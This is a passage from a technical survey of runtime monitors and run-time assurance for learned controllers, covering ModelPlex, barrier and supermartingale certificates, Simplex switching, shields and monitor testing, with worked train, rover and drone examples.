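The prover cannot prove these conditions in advance because they depend on the measurements. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, describes the monitor as finishing the proof at run time by plugging in the measured values. Deriving the conditions automatically also avoids mistakes. Mitsch and Platzer give the example of a model that resets its timer with t := 0. A programmer might copy this as the check t = 0, which would be wrong because the timer has been running since the reset.

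The finished monitors are small. For a water tank, a cruise control, a ground robot and a speed-limit system, the formulas that check the controller's actions contained 12 to 163 operators. Deriving them took 0.3 to 23 seconds with the faster of two methods. Evaluating such a formula takes time proportional to its length. The program uses interval arithmetic, so a rounding error can cause a false alarm but cannot make the monitor miss a failed condition.

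In a simulated water tank, the action monitor rejected an excessive inflow after 4 seconds. An unexpected extra inflow began at 12 seconds, and the response monitor detected it at 14 seconds, when the next measurement arrived. The action monitor alone would have missed it because the controller's command was acceptable. The fail-safe action kept the tank from overflowing, but this was one run with a small disturbance.

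With larger deviations, a correct alarm can come too late. Suppose the train has 120 metres left and brakes, but wet rails halve the braking rate to 1 metre per second squared. After one second its speed is 19 metres per second instead of 18, so the monitor raises an alarm. The train now needs 180 metres to stop but has about 100 left.

Before each action, ModelPlex's third monitor checks that the invariant would still hold one cycle later under the worst deviation within a stated bound. This covers a brief disturbance but not brakes that stay weak, which the engineer has to include in the model from the start. With b = 1, the train moving at 20 metres per second needs 241 metres ahead of it before it may accelerate, instead of 131.

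Exact equations would also raise an alarm at every small sensor error, so a practical model includes tolerances. In the basic water-tank model, the inflow f may be at most (m − x)/ε, where m is the maximum level, x the current level and ε the longest time between control decisions. With sensor error up to u, actual flow up to d times the commanded flow and a clock that runs slow by up to a fraction c, the limit becomes

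f ≤ (m − x − u)(1 − c) / (dε)

For m = 1, x = 0.6 and ε = 2, the exact limit is 0.20. With u = 0.05, d = 1.1 and c = 0.02, it falls to 0.16.

### Limits that tighten as data arrive

A train that must assume the worst about its brakes will run slowly even on a dry day. Feng and colleagues let the monitor start with cautious limits and relax them as it collects measurements. In one of their models, a commanded acceleration u produces an actual acceleration θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The test uses an upper and a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ. These examples continue the one above, with invented bounds:

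| Bounds | Highest acceleration | Weakest braking | Distance needed to accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ from 0.7 to 1.3, φ at most 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 213 m |
| θ from 0.95 to 1.05, φ at most 0.05 | 1.1 | 1.85 | 141 m |
| θ = 1 and φ = 0, known exactly | 1 | 2 | 131 m |

The engineer does the proof once, with the bounds left as symbols, so it doesn't have to be repeated when their values change. They must show that the invariant implies safety, that every cycle preserves it, that some permitted action always exists, and that tightening a bound never makes an acceptable state unacceptable. Each rule for updating a bound from data needs a proof too. Across the case studies, 27 of 32 such proofs were automatic or nearly so, and an experienced user could do each of the others in under an hour.

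Because measurements are noisy, each new bound has a small probability of being wrong. The monitor subtracts this probability from a fixed safety budget, such as one in a million, and stops updating when too little is left. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and each bound is allowed a 10⁻⁸ probability of being wrong, a bound based on a single measurement needs a margin of 0.56, while one based on the average of 25 measurements needs 0.11.

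This calculation is valid only if the choice of measurements doesn't depend on their values. Otherwise the agent could keep the most favourable readings and discard the rest. For the same reason, the monitor never reuses a measurement in a later cycle.

Some unknowns vary from place to place. In another version of the train example, the slope of the track is unknown but changes at a limited rate. If its effect on acceleration can change by at most 0.001 per metre, a bound measured at one point loosens by 0.1 over the next 100 metres.

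### Barrier certificates

The spare stopping distance, e − x − v²/2b, is an example of a barrier certificate. This is a function B that assigns a number to every state s and meets three conditions:

1. B(s) ≥ 0 in every start state.
2. B(s) < 0 in every unsafe state.
3. ∇B(s) · ṡ + α(B(s)) ≥ 0 in every state where B(s) ≥ 0.

Here ṡ is the rate at which the state changes, so ∇B(s) · ṡ is the rate at which B changes. The function α is strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0. B may therefore fall quickly while it is large, but it cannot fall once it reaches zero. A run that starts with B ≥ 0 never reaches an unsafe state.

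For the train, with α(B) = B, the third condition limits acceleration to b(B/v − 1). At 20 metres per second with b = 2, the limit is 2 when 140 metres are left and 0 when 120 are left. At 110 metres the limit is −1, so the train has to brake at half strength or more. The condition must hold at every instant, but unlike the train's test above, it does not allow for the time between control decisions.

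For a train, the formula for B comes from physics. For more complicated systems, researchers often train a second neural network alongside the policy to serve as B. Training fits this network to the conditions only at sampled states, so the conditions still have to be verified everywhere else.

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) explains why fully verifying a neural certificate takes so much computation. A simple method checks a grid of points, spaced closely enough that the certificate's value cannot change much between them. If this takes 100 points along each dimension, a system with six state variables needs 100⁶, or a trillion. Checking along a single run takes about 100 points. Full verification therefore spends most of its computation on states that the system will never visit.

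### Verifying only what lies ahead

The run isn't known in advance, but the states reachable in the next few seconds are limited. At every step, the monitor of Henzinger and colleagues does the following:

1. Calculate a region that contains every state the system could reach within the lookahead horizon, given the range of possible commands.
2. If the region contains no unsafe state, continue.
3. Otherwise, search between the current state and an unsafe one for a point where B = 0.
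4. Find the piece of the network that contains this point. A network of ReLU units is linear within each piece, so checking the certificate's conditions there only requires solving linear inequalities.
5. Check neighbouring pieces along the boundary B = 0, as far as the region extends. Raise an alarm if any piece fails.

If the monitor reads the state every ε seconds and the fail-safe response takes h seconds, the monitor must verify 2ε + h seconds ahead and finish the calculation in less than ε seconds. With readings every 0.1 seconds and a response that takes 5 seconds, it must verify 5.2 seconds ahead.

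Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on a simulated satellite that approaches another while staying within its line of sight. The state has three numbers for relative position and three for relative velocity. They trained certificates of four sizes and ran each from 323 random starting states. Each lookahead step is 0.1 seconds.

| Certificate network | Full verification | Alarms: 40 steps ahead | Alarms: 120 steps | Alarms: 200 steps |
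|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 units | Valid, after 50 s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 units | Valid, after 253 s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 units | No answer after 2 hours | 5 | 63 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 units | Invalid, after 6 s | 5 | 68 | 181 |

The 8-layer network's result is the best argument for the method, because the monitor found faults in a certificate that full verification could not settle. The exact counts for this network are less certain. The runs with and without an alarm add up to only 306 at the longest horizon, and the number without an alarm matches the 16-layer network's at every horizon, so one row may contain a copying error.

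The average overhead stayed below 16 milliseconds per step, well within the 100 available. However, the guarantee requires every step to finish in time, and the average doesn't show how long the slowest step took. A late answer is most dangerous near the certificate's boundary, where Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation can take longer because there are more pieces to check.

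An alarm here means that the certificate fails somewhere the satellite could reach, not that the satellite will leave the safe region. The paper doesn't report how many runs with an alarm would have ended in a violation, so the monitor's false-alarm rate for actual violations is unknown. The paper also leaves a gap, because the certificate's conditions depend on the command the policy would give at each boundary state, but the monitor has only the range of possible commands. Even if that range includes a suitable command, the policy may not choose it.

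### Certificates for random systems

In a random system, even a valid certificate value can move the wrong way by chance. A supermartingale certificate therefore restricts only the expected change:

E[f(next state) | current state] − f(current state) ≤ l(current state)

The function f is the certificate, and l, usually negative, is the largest expected change that the proof allows. Depending on the other conditions, such a certificate can prove that a system stays safe with a given probability or that it eventually reaches a target.

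*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this condition still holds after deployment. In its example, a robot moves 0.01 units towards its target with probability 3/4 and slips back 0.01 units with probability 1/4. If f is the distance to the target, its expected change is −0.005 per step. A hill missing from the model can make slips more likely, but a single slip doesn't prove that the condition has failed, because the model also allows slips.

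The monitor collects evidence by placing imaginary bets. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each step by 1 + λW, where λ is the stake, between 0 and 1. The score W measures how far the change in f exceeded the allowed change. For the robot, W is 0.75 after a slip and −0.25 after a forward step. With a stake of 0.5, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step by 0.875. If the model is right, the average factor is

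0.25 × 1.375 + 0.75 × 0.875 = 1

so the wealth has no tendency to grow. If the robot slips three quarters of the time, the average factor is 1.25.

The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/δ. Ville's inequality guarantees that, while the condition holds, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, however long the run. The basic conformal guarantee covers only one check. With δ = 0.05, the threshold is 20, and a robot that slips three quarters of the time would typically reach it in about 15 steps.

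An alarm means the observed data are strong evidence against the expected-decrease condition, so the proof may no longer apply. It doesn't predict when a violation will occur. A change that leaves the condition intact should rarely cause an alarm.

The test has no comparable limit on missed changes. Giacobbe and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the stake from past scores. One weights all scores equally, one favours recent scores, and one favours scores from nearby states. The table shows how many of 50 runs triggered an alarm and, where at least half did, the median delay, measured in observations.

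| Change to the system | Observations in which the condition fails | Equal weights | Recent scores | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 38% | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Water tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Linear controller, 5% weaker | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
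| Linear controller, 20% weaker | 100% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

Favouring nearby states works much better when the condition fails in only part of the state space, because harmless steps elsewhere no longer make the failure harder to detect. In tests of 16 learned controllers with neural certificates under changed conditions, this version raised an alarm in 43% of runs, compared with 11% for each of the others.

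Even the successful detections took hundreds or thousands of observations, far more than a Cart-Pole episode provides. The method suits systems that run for days, such as a building's heating, and is more useful for deciding whether a proof needs revision than for stopping an imminent accident.

### What the guarantee rests on

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that a safety proof is only as good as its model. ModelPlex checks the model only at each measurement, so the guarantee also needs a limit on how far the real system can deviate between measurements. Feng and colleagues assume that the formula relating commands to acceleration has the right form and that the noise follows a known distribution. Monitoring cannot help with a danger that the model omits, such as a second train on the track.

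Sensor errors can make a monitor approve an unsafe action. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems with incomplete measurements, and its guarantee depends on current sensor readings and control choices. Suppose the train's position sensor always reads 20 metres too far back. When 120 metres remain, the monitor uses 140 metres in its calculation and permits acceleration, so the train overruns. As with the cart's shifted position sensor, comparing successive readings does not reveal the error. A policy that works from camera images adds another source of error, because separate software must estimate the positions and speeds used in the proof.

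The monitor and the fail-safe response also have to run on time. The train's test assumes the next check comes within one second. If it comes after two seconds, a train that began accelerating with 140 metres left will have covered 42 metres and need another 121 to stop, so it will stop 23 metres past the limit.

A proof can also cover the software itself. Mitsch and Platzer left open the step from the monitor's formula to the machine code that runs it. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) addressed that step with verified compilation and tried the resulting controller and monitors on ordinary robot hardware. Their proof still depends on the physical model, which the monitors check as the robot moves.

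## What happens after an alarm

The usual way to act on an alarm is run-time assurance, which combines an untrusted controller, such as a trained policy, with a monitor and a simpler backup controller. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which control engineers introduced in the 1990s to try new control software on a running machine.

### The Simplex architecture

Simplex repeats four steps in every control cycle:

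1. The policy reads the state and proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state that this action would lead to.
3. If the backup controller could keep the system safe from that state, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over.

The guarantee depends on the recoverable set R, which contains no unsafe states. From any state in R, the backup's next action leads to another state in R. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a system starting in R stays safe if the policy acts only when its action keeps the system in R. The proof does not depend on how the policy works, so nobody has to verify the network.

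Many designs switch to the backup controller only when a forecast of the policy's behavior reaches an unsafe state, which can be too late. In a three-state counterexample by Miller and colleagues, the policy moves the system into a state that is still safe but from which both controllers lead to a violation. A longer forecast helps only if it is longer than the time between entering such a state and the violation. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, calls a monitor that waits until the backup can no longer recover "late by construction".

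Switching at the edge of R can also be stricter than necessary, because it keeps the policy out of states that the policy might pass through safely but from which the backup would fail.

The size of R depends on what the backup can do. Al-Eryani requires the backup to have more control authority than the policy, because otherwise it may be unable to undo the policy's actions. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, study a simulated artificial pancreas where this is impossible. The backup can only switch off the insulin pump and can't remove insulin the patient has already received. The monitor therefore has to reject any dose that would later take blood glucose below the safe range even with the pump off.

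### When the alarm has to come

Suppose the policy would cause a violation at time t_v if nobody intervened, and the monitor raises its alarm at time t_a. The backup's first command takes effect only after the delays for sensing, computing and switching. If the backup must take over at least r seconds before t_v to prevent the violation, then

t_v − t_a ≥ d_sensing + d_computing + d_switching + r

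The left side is the lead time, and r is the recovery time. A monitor that checks at fixed intervals needs one more interval of lead time, because the danger may arise just after a check.

Phan and colleagues' simulated rover is used as an example here. Its top speed is 0.8 metres per second, it brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, and its monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. It must stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle, plus 0.01 metres to allow for gaps between its sensors. Stopping from full speed takes 0.5 seconds and 0.8² / (2 × 1.6) = 0.2 metres. Without braking, the rover would cover that distance in 0.25 seconds, so r is 0.25. The three delays below are invented.

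| | Time | Distance at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next check | 0.10 s | 0.080 m |
| Sensing | 0.05 s | 0.040 m |
| Computing | 0.02 s | 0.016 m |
| Switching | 0.08 s | 0.064 m |
| Recovery | 0.25 s | 0.200 m |
| Total | 0.50 s | 0.400 m |

With the 0.21 metres of clearance added, the monitor has to allow for an obstacle 0.61 metres away. If the alarm came at 0.5 metres, the rover would travel 0.12 metres before the brakes came on and another 0.2 metres while braking. It would stop 0.18 metres from the obstacle, which is a violation. Phan and colleagues' rule switches at 0.49 metres at full speed because it allows for only one control step of delay.

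A slower rover needs more room than its current stopping distance. At 0.4 metres per second it can stop in 0.05 metres, but the policy could accelerate it to full speed in the 0.25 seconds before the backup acts. The rover would cover 0.15 metres in that time and then need another 0.2 metres to stop.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common shortcut, in which the engineer shrinks the recoverable set by the most the state can change in one time step, and the backup takes over when the state leaves the smaller set. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) gives a similar rule in units of time, where the switch happens as soon as the remaining margin is one sampling interval or less. This rule assumes that switching is instantaneous, so on a real machine the engineer has to add the switching delays.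 Whether SMARLA's average lead time of 3 steps on the highway is long enough depends on how long a step lasts and how well the car brakes.

Every such rule depends on accurate measurements, as the train with the faulty position sensor showed. Al-Eryani derives conditions under which a switching rule can still be evaluated on corrupted data. Essentially, the trustworthy measurements must be enough to determine which side of the safety boundary the system is on.

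### How far ahead to look

Delays missing from the model can matter more than those it includes. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues tested Simplex on a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. Every 50 milliseconds, the monitor predicted where the proposed action would take the robot. It switched to a backup controller unless the predicted state lay in a region from which that controller could provably return the robot to the path.

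The researchers reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 simulated runs. Looking one step ahead still kept the robot within 1 metre in every run, in a simulation that used the same equations as the proof. The researchers then injected faults on the physical robot. The table gives their total results across three curves and three choices of backup.

| Look-ahead | Takeovers | Violations | Largest deviation |
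|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The proof's model had no wheel slip, motor delay or limit on acceleration. The longer look-ahead makes up for these omissions, but Jäger and colleagues found the right length by trial, so the proof does not cover it. All three violations at 10 steps occurred when the monitor could choose between two backups, and the researchers attribute them to switching directly to the faster one. Computing time was not an issue, as a decision took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 at most.

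They also let a neural network that had learned from a human driver steer the robot around an urban track, with a look-ahead of 12 steps. In three runs, the backup took over about once per run, for at most roughly a second, and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. They didn't test the network driving alone, so it isn't clear that the takeovers were necessary.

Looking further ahead can also cause unnecessary takeovers. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the false-rejection rate in fault-free runs rose from 1% at a horizon of 1 to 11% at a horizon of 6, then fell to 2% at 8. The success rates are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six runs per horizon, so the drop at 8 may be chance.

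### Learning the switching rule

The recoverable set is hard to calculate when the machine is complicated. Two studies used reinforcement learning to find the switching rule instead. In both, the untrusted controller was conventional software, so the results don't show how the rules would work with a trained policy.

Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a six-rotor drone that had to stay inside a box of permitted airspace. In random wind, the drone left the box on about a quarter of flights under its autopilot. The backup cut the motors and released a parachute, so the autopilot could not resume control.

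The switching rule received a penalty of 1 if the drone left the box and a penalty of α for releasing the parachute. If the drone can leave only once and the parachute always works, the best rule is to release it when the probability of leaving exceeds α. The researchers used a linear Q-function because engineers can inspect a linear rule more easily than a neural network. Its inputs were the drone's speed and distance from the edges of the box, the wind, and whether the parachute was out.

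Ordinary random exploration failed during training. If it releases the parachute on 1% of steps, a 500-step flight has a 99% chance of ending with a parachute release, so the learner rarely experiences a completed mission. Lazarus and colleagues therefore began training with flights controlled by a simple rule that released the parachute at a fixed distance from the edge.

The learned rule kept the drone inside more often than the fixed-distance rule at the same rate of parachute releases. This makes sense because a fixed distance ignores speed and wind. The paper presents the result only as a curve and doesn't report the share of time the autopilot stayed in charge.

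Miller and colleagues do report that share. Their learner earns a reward for each step under the untrusted controller and pays a large penalty for reaching an unsafe state. With a maximum reward of r per step and n possible states, the penalty is

r / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

A run's total reward can never exceed r / (1 − γ). By the first violation, discounting has multiplied the penalty by more than γⁿ, so the penalty always outweighs the reward. The longer runs use the 400-step limit in place of n. With γ = 0.995 and r = 1, this gives a penalty of about 1,485.

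They compared the learned rule with one that calculates every state the untrusted controller could reach and switches if any is unsafe. The table shows the share of time the untrusted controller was in control, averaged over 100 simulated runs.

| Scenario | Learned rule | Reachability rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| Following a vehicle | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| Following a vehicle, with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
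| Aircraft in formation | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four followers | 46.8% | 53.8% |

Neither rule had a safety failure in these runs. The learned rule used the untrusted controller much more in three scenarios and less in the other two. With four followers, the learned rule took 6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 876 for the other rule.

No failures in 100 runs is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%. The proof doesn't rule out such a rate, because it assumes a known start state and an exactly calculated total reward, while the experiments used a trained network and varied the starting conditions.

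### Blocking single actions

A shield blocks individual unsafe actions and otherwise leaves the policy in control. The train's acceleration test, derived from a safety proof, is one example. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two places to put a shield.

A shield placed before the policy gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. Suppose a driving policy has Q-values of 58 for overtaking, 55 for staying in lane and 40 for braking. If overtaking is unsafe, the policy stays in lane, its best remaining option. This works only if the policy's software can accept such a list.

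A shield can be placed after the policy, where it checks each chosen action and replaces any that are unsafe. It works even with a vendor's sealed policy, but without access to the Q-values, it might brake when staying in lane would have been just as safe.

To build a shield with an absolute guarantee, an engineer starts with the unsafe states and works backwards. A state is dangerous if, whatever the policy does, the environment can force the system into an unsafe or dangerous state. The engineer keeps marking states as dangerous until no more qualify. In one example, a drone can fly north or east, but the wind may push it north-east when it flies north. In a cell just west of a building, flying east hits the building and flying north might, so the cell is dangerous. The next cell to the west is then dangerous too. The shield allows only actions that avoid all these cells.

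This can rule out too many actions when the worst case is very unlikely. A probabilistic shield instead limits the risk over a fixed number of steps. The number is fixed because even a risk of 0.1% per step adds up to 63% after 1,000 steps and eventually to near certainty.

Checking each action separately isn't enough to limit the total risk. Suppose a risky action has a 10% chance of causing a violation, a safe alternative always exists, and the limit is 10% over four steps. The shield could allow the risky action at every step because the risk would stay within the limit if the policy acted safely afterwards. But if the policy takes the risky action all four times, the total risk is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The shield therefore has to track how much risk the policy has already taken.

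Calculating a shield for every state in advance can take too much time and memory. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, calculate it during the run. While a service robot drives down a corridor, the shield calculates the risk of each turn the robot could take at the end, accounting for every way other robots might move in the meantime. It then blocks any turn whose risk over the next k steps is too high compared with the safest one.

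The relative limit always leaves at least one action available. If the three possible turns have risks of 30%, 32% and 60%, an absolute limit of 10% would block them all, while a relative one might allow the first two. However, the robot then takes a risk of at least 30%, so the shield should also raise an alarm in such cases.

The method has no upper limit on computing time, so the robot must be able to wait safely if the answer is late. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues recommend a k larger than the number of steps between decisions. The method would suit Cart-Pole badly, since the pole falls unless the policy acts at every step.

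### Shields for uncertain models

These shields assume that the engineer knows the transition probabilities. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate them from samples and give each one a confidence interval. The shield keeps a violation budget y, which is the probability of a violation that the policy may still risk. It assigns a new budget v(s′) to every possible next state and allows an action only if

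max over P of Σ P(s′) · v(s′) ≤ y

where P ranges over all probabilities within the intervals. Each v(s′) must be at least as high as the lowest risk that any policy could guarantee from that state. If the policy chooses actions at random, the left side is an average over its choices.

Suppose the risk budget is 0.1 and an action may lead to an icy state, from which even the best policy has a 0.6 risk of a violation. The other outcome carries no risk. If the estimated probability of reaching the ice is 0.1, the expected risk is 0.06, so a shield using the estimate would allow the action. If the interval for that probability runs from 0.05 to 0.2, the worst-case risk is 0.12, so the robust shield blocks the action.

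Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that obeys the shield meets the safety limit if the true probabilities lie within the intervals. They set the intervals to contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence. The engineer must also know either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability of any possible transition, because no number of samples can prove that a transition never happens.

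In simulated tests with 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action, the robust shields met the safety limit wherever the researchers could build them. Shields based on point estimates often failed to meet it when samples were scarce. The robust shields' added safety came with lower rewards, and with very few samples the intervals were sometimes too wide to build a shield. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, so the tests are weaker evidence than the proof.

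### Handing control back

The original Simplex architecture left the backup in charge until a person re-enabled the controller it had replaced. Returning control automatically lets the policy finish its task, but doing so as soon as the policy's next action is acceptable can cause rapid switching between the policy and the backup.

Suppose the rover is 0.25 metres from an obstacle and its policy keeps choosing to accelerate towards it. One step of acceleration is acceptable but a second is not, so the backup controller brakes. The rover stops after one step, still 0.23 metres away, and the policy regains control and accelerates again. The rover never violates its safety property, but it moves jerkily as control switches back and forth between the policy and the backup. This switching wears out motors, and the rover makes little progress.

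The remedy is to require a larger margin for handing control back than for taking it away. Phan and colleagues return control to the rover's policy only when the nearest obstacle is at least

5 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.81 metres

away. The first term is the distance covered in five steps at full speed, so the backup won't need to take over again for at least four steps. Their general formula for this rule contains a mistake. It uses the largest distance to any state that would trigger a switch, but the margin depends on the smallest.

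For the artificial pancreas, the policy is simulated for 10 steps and regains control if no alarm would occur. This can return control earlier when the policy is heading away from danger, but it requires a model of how the patient will respond.

Jäger and colleagues hand control back when the robot is well inside a region where its backup is provably stable. They tried three sizes for the extra margin, including zero, and found no consistent difference, probably because the hand-back region was already well inside the boundary where the backup takes over.

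Blending the policy's command with the backup controller's avoids sudden changes. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes this for systems such as pacemakers, which are sensitive to small changes in control. The blended command is (1 − w) times the policy's action plus w times the backup's, and w rises as danger approaches. But a mixture of two safe commands can be unsafe. For example, if the policy steers left around a tree and the backup steers right, their average steers into the tree.

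### States the policy never saw

When the rover's backup takes over, it brakes to a stop, turns to a randomly chosen safe heading and drives until there is enough space to hand control back. The policy then resumes from that position and heading. If training did not include similar states, the policy's good record in uninterrupted runs is weak evidence of how it will behave next. An out-of-distribution detector may also raise an alarm right after the hand-back and trigger another takeover. Engineers should therefore include takeovers in their test runs and start some runs from the states in which the backup leaves the system.

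The opposite problem affects policies trained with a backup or shield. Phan and colleagues trained agents to balance a pendulum, replacing every unrecoverable action with one from the backup. When they tested the trained policies without these corrections, all 1,000 runs led to an unrecoverable action, after about 15 steps on average. Policies trained with a penalty for such actions took none in 1,000 runs of 500 steps. The corrected agents had never experienced the consequences of an unrecoverable action, so they had not learned to avoid one.

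In a two-player version of the computer game Snake, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues found that most policies trained with a shield behaved less safely once it was removed than policies trained without one, even when the shield also penalised blocked actions. An operator who receives a policy trained this way should deploy it with its shield.

Phan and colleagues also retrain the rover's policy while the backup is in control. Before retraining, 100 of 1,000 test runs would have triggered a takeover. After about 71,000 updates, only 8 would have, and the share of runs that reached the target rose from 86.5% to 97.0%. The obstacles stayed in the same places, which probably made the improvement easier. Like the train's safety proof, the recoverable set remains valid after retraining, but a monitor like SMARLA would need new training runs.

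### Warning or taking over

Much of the argument for monitors that warn without forcing an action is that they are flexible. An engineer can respond to a warning by slowing the machine, calling a supervisor or only recording the event, and can change the response later without changing the monitor. The monitor doesn't interrupt the policy, so a false alarm does little harm and the monitor's test results still apply. A warning also doesn't require a safe backup, which some systems lack. In Xie and colleagues' fuel system, switching to the backup reduced safety.

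The case for enforcement is that a warning alone does not prevent an accident, and people are often too slow to act on one. A supervisor who takes one second to press the stop button adds 0.8 metres to the distance the rover needs to stop. Enforcement also makes a proof of safety possible, since nobody can prove that a supervisor will respond in time.

The choice partly depends on how many alarms are right. If a share p of alarms is right, the backup prevents a share e of the violations it responds to, a violation costs H and an unnecessary takeover costs C, then taking over is worthwhile on average when

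p · e · H > (1 − p) · C

About 47% of SMARLA's highway alarms were right by the lowest estimate. With a backup that prevents 80% of the predicted collisions, automatic takeover does more good than harm if a collision is at least 1.4 times as bad as an unnecessary takeover. If the policy crashed a tenth as often, only about 8% of the alarms would be right, and a collision would have to be 14 times as bad. For a car at speed, a collision is almost certainly that much worse, unless the takeover itself is dangerous, as sudden braking in front of a lorry would be.

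An engineer can also combine the two, using a learned predictor to warn early and a Simplex monitor to take over at the edge of the recoverable set. The predictor's false alarms then never interrupt the policy, and the violations it misses don't weaken the guarantee.

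## Testing the monitor

A learned predictor and a Simplex monitor are both programs, and either can have coding errors or prediction errors. A coding error makes the program depart from its specification. For example, if a programmer writes x > 2.4 instead of |x| > 2.4, the monitor misses every cart that leaves the track on the left. SMARLA's 19 missed highway collisions were probably prediction errors, in which the program works as its designers intended but the forecast is wrong.

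A verdict has a known right answer, so one wrong verdict means the code has a bug, which the programmer can fix. Some prediction errors will always remain, so the tester needs many runs to estimate how often they occur.

### Comparing verdicts with a second monitor

A good way to find errors in a monitor's code is to run a second, simpler program on the same records and compare the verdicts. In *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, Schneider, Basin and colleagues wrote a monitor and proved that its output matches the definition of the logic. They then generated thousands of random formulas, ran each one on four random records, and compared the monitor's verdicts with those of two established tools, MonPoly and DejaVu.

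MonPoly had two coding errors. It reported a violation at a position beyond the end of the record, and it mishandled a type of formula that triggered heavily optimised code. DejaVu differed from the proved monitor in three ways, but two of these came from its definition of "there exists", which covers only values that have already appeared in the record. When two programs disagree, a person therefore has to decide which is right. The proved monitor also reused MonPoly's parser, so the comparison could not reveal parser errors.

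If a monitor has only a few possible inputs, a tester can try every short sequence of them. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), a study of monitors for agents built on language models, uses a rule that allows a repair only if an approval is at most six steps old and a checkpoint is at most three. The researchers compared their monitor with an independent program on all 1,554 sequences of up to four events and found no mismatch in 5,910 verdicts. Four events are too few to reach the six-step limit, so they also tested approvals up to eight steps old and checkpoints up to five.

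The checking tools can have bugs too. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes how randomly generated programs exposed fifty bugs in Frama-C, a tool that analyses C programs. Frama-C in turn exposed bugs in the program generator.

### Mutated specifications

A monitor can pass every test because the tests are too easy. To check for this, a tester makes copies of the specification with small changes, called mutants, and looks for a test run on which each mutant gives a different verdict from the original. If there is no such run for a mutant, the tests would not reveal the same mistake if a programmer made it.

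Suppose the test set for "always |x| ≤ 2.4" has five hand-written records, A to E. The cart stays near the centre in A, reaches 2.6 in B and −2.6 in C, and turns back after reaching exactly 2.4 in D and 2.45 in E.

| Mutant | Records that reveal it |
|---|---|
| Always x ≤ 2.4 | C |
| Always \|x\| < 2.4 | D |
| Always \|x\| ≤ 2.5 | E |
| Eventually \|x\| ≤ 2.4 | B, C, E |

A tester with only A and B, the two most obvious records, would detect only the last mutant.

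*Verification of Quantitative Temporal Properties in RealTime-DEVS* (2024) treats each mutated property as a way a developer might have misread a timing requirement. A model checker searches for a run that satisfies the original property but violates the mutated one, and this run becomes a test case.

### Injected faults and damaged policies

Correct code can still receive bad data. In fault injection, the tester deliberately causes a fault in a sensor, a motor or the monitor's own timing and checks the response. The tester should do this while the policy is running, so that the policy reacts to the fault as it would in use.

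| Fault in Cart-Pole | Expected response |
|---|---|
| The position reading is missing | The monitor reports the lost input at once |
| The position reading freezes | The monitor reports a fault when the velocity reading shows that the cart is moving |
| Every position reads 0.5 units too far left | None, unless there is a second sensor |
| Every reading arrives 5 steps late | The alarm still leaves enough lead time |
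| The motor pushes the wrong way | The monitor reports within a few steps that the motion contradicts the command |
| The monitor takes too long to calculate | The backup controller takes over |

The first fault exposes a common mistake. Many programs represent a missing number as NaN ("not a number"), and in most programming languages the comparison NaN > 2.4 is false. A monitor that raises an alarm only when |x| > 2.4 would therefore miss a dead sensor. A monitor that raises an alarm unless |x| ≤ 2.4 would detect it, because that comparison is also false for NaN.

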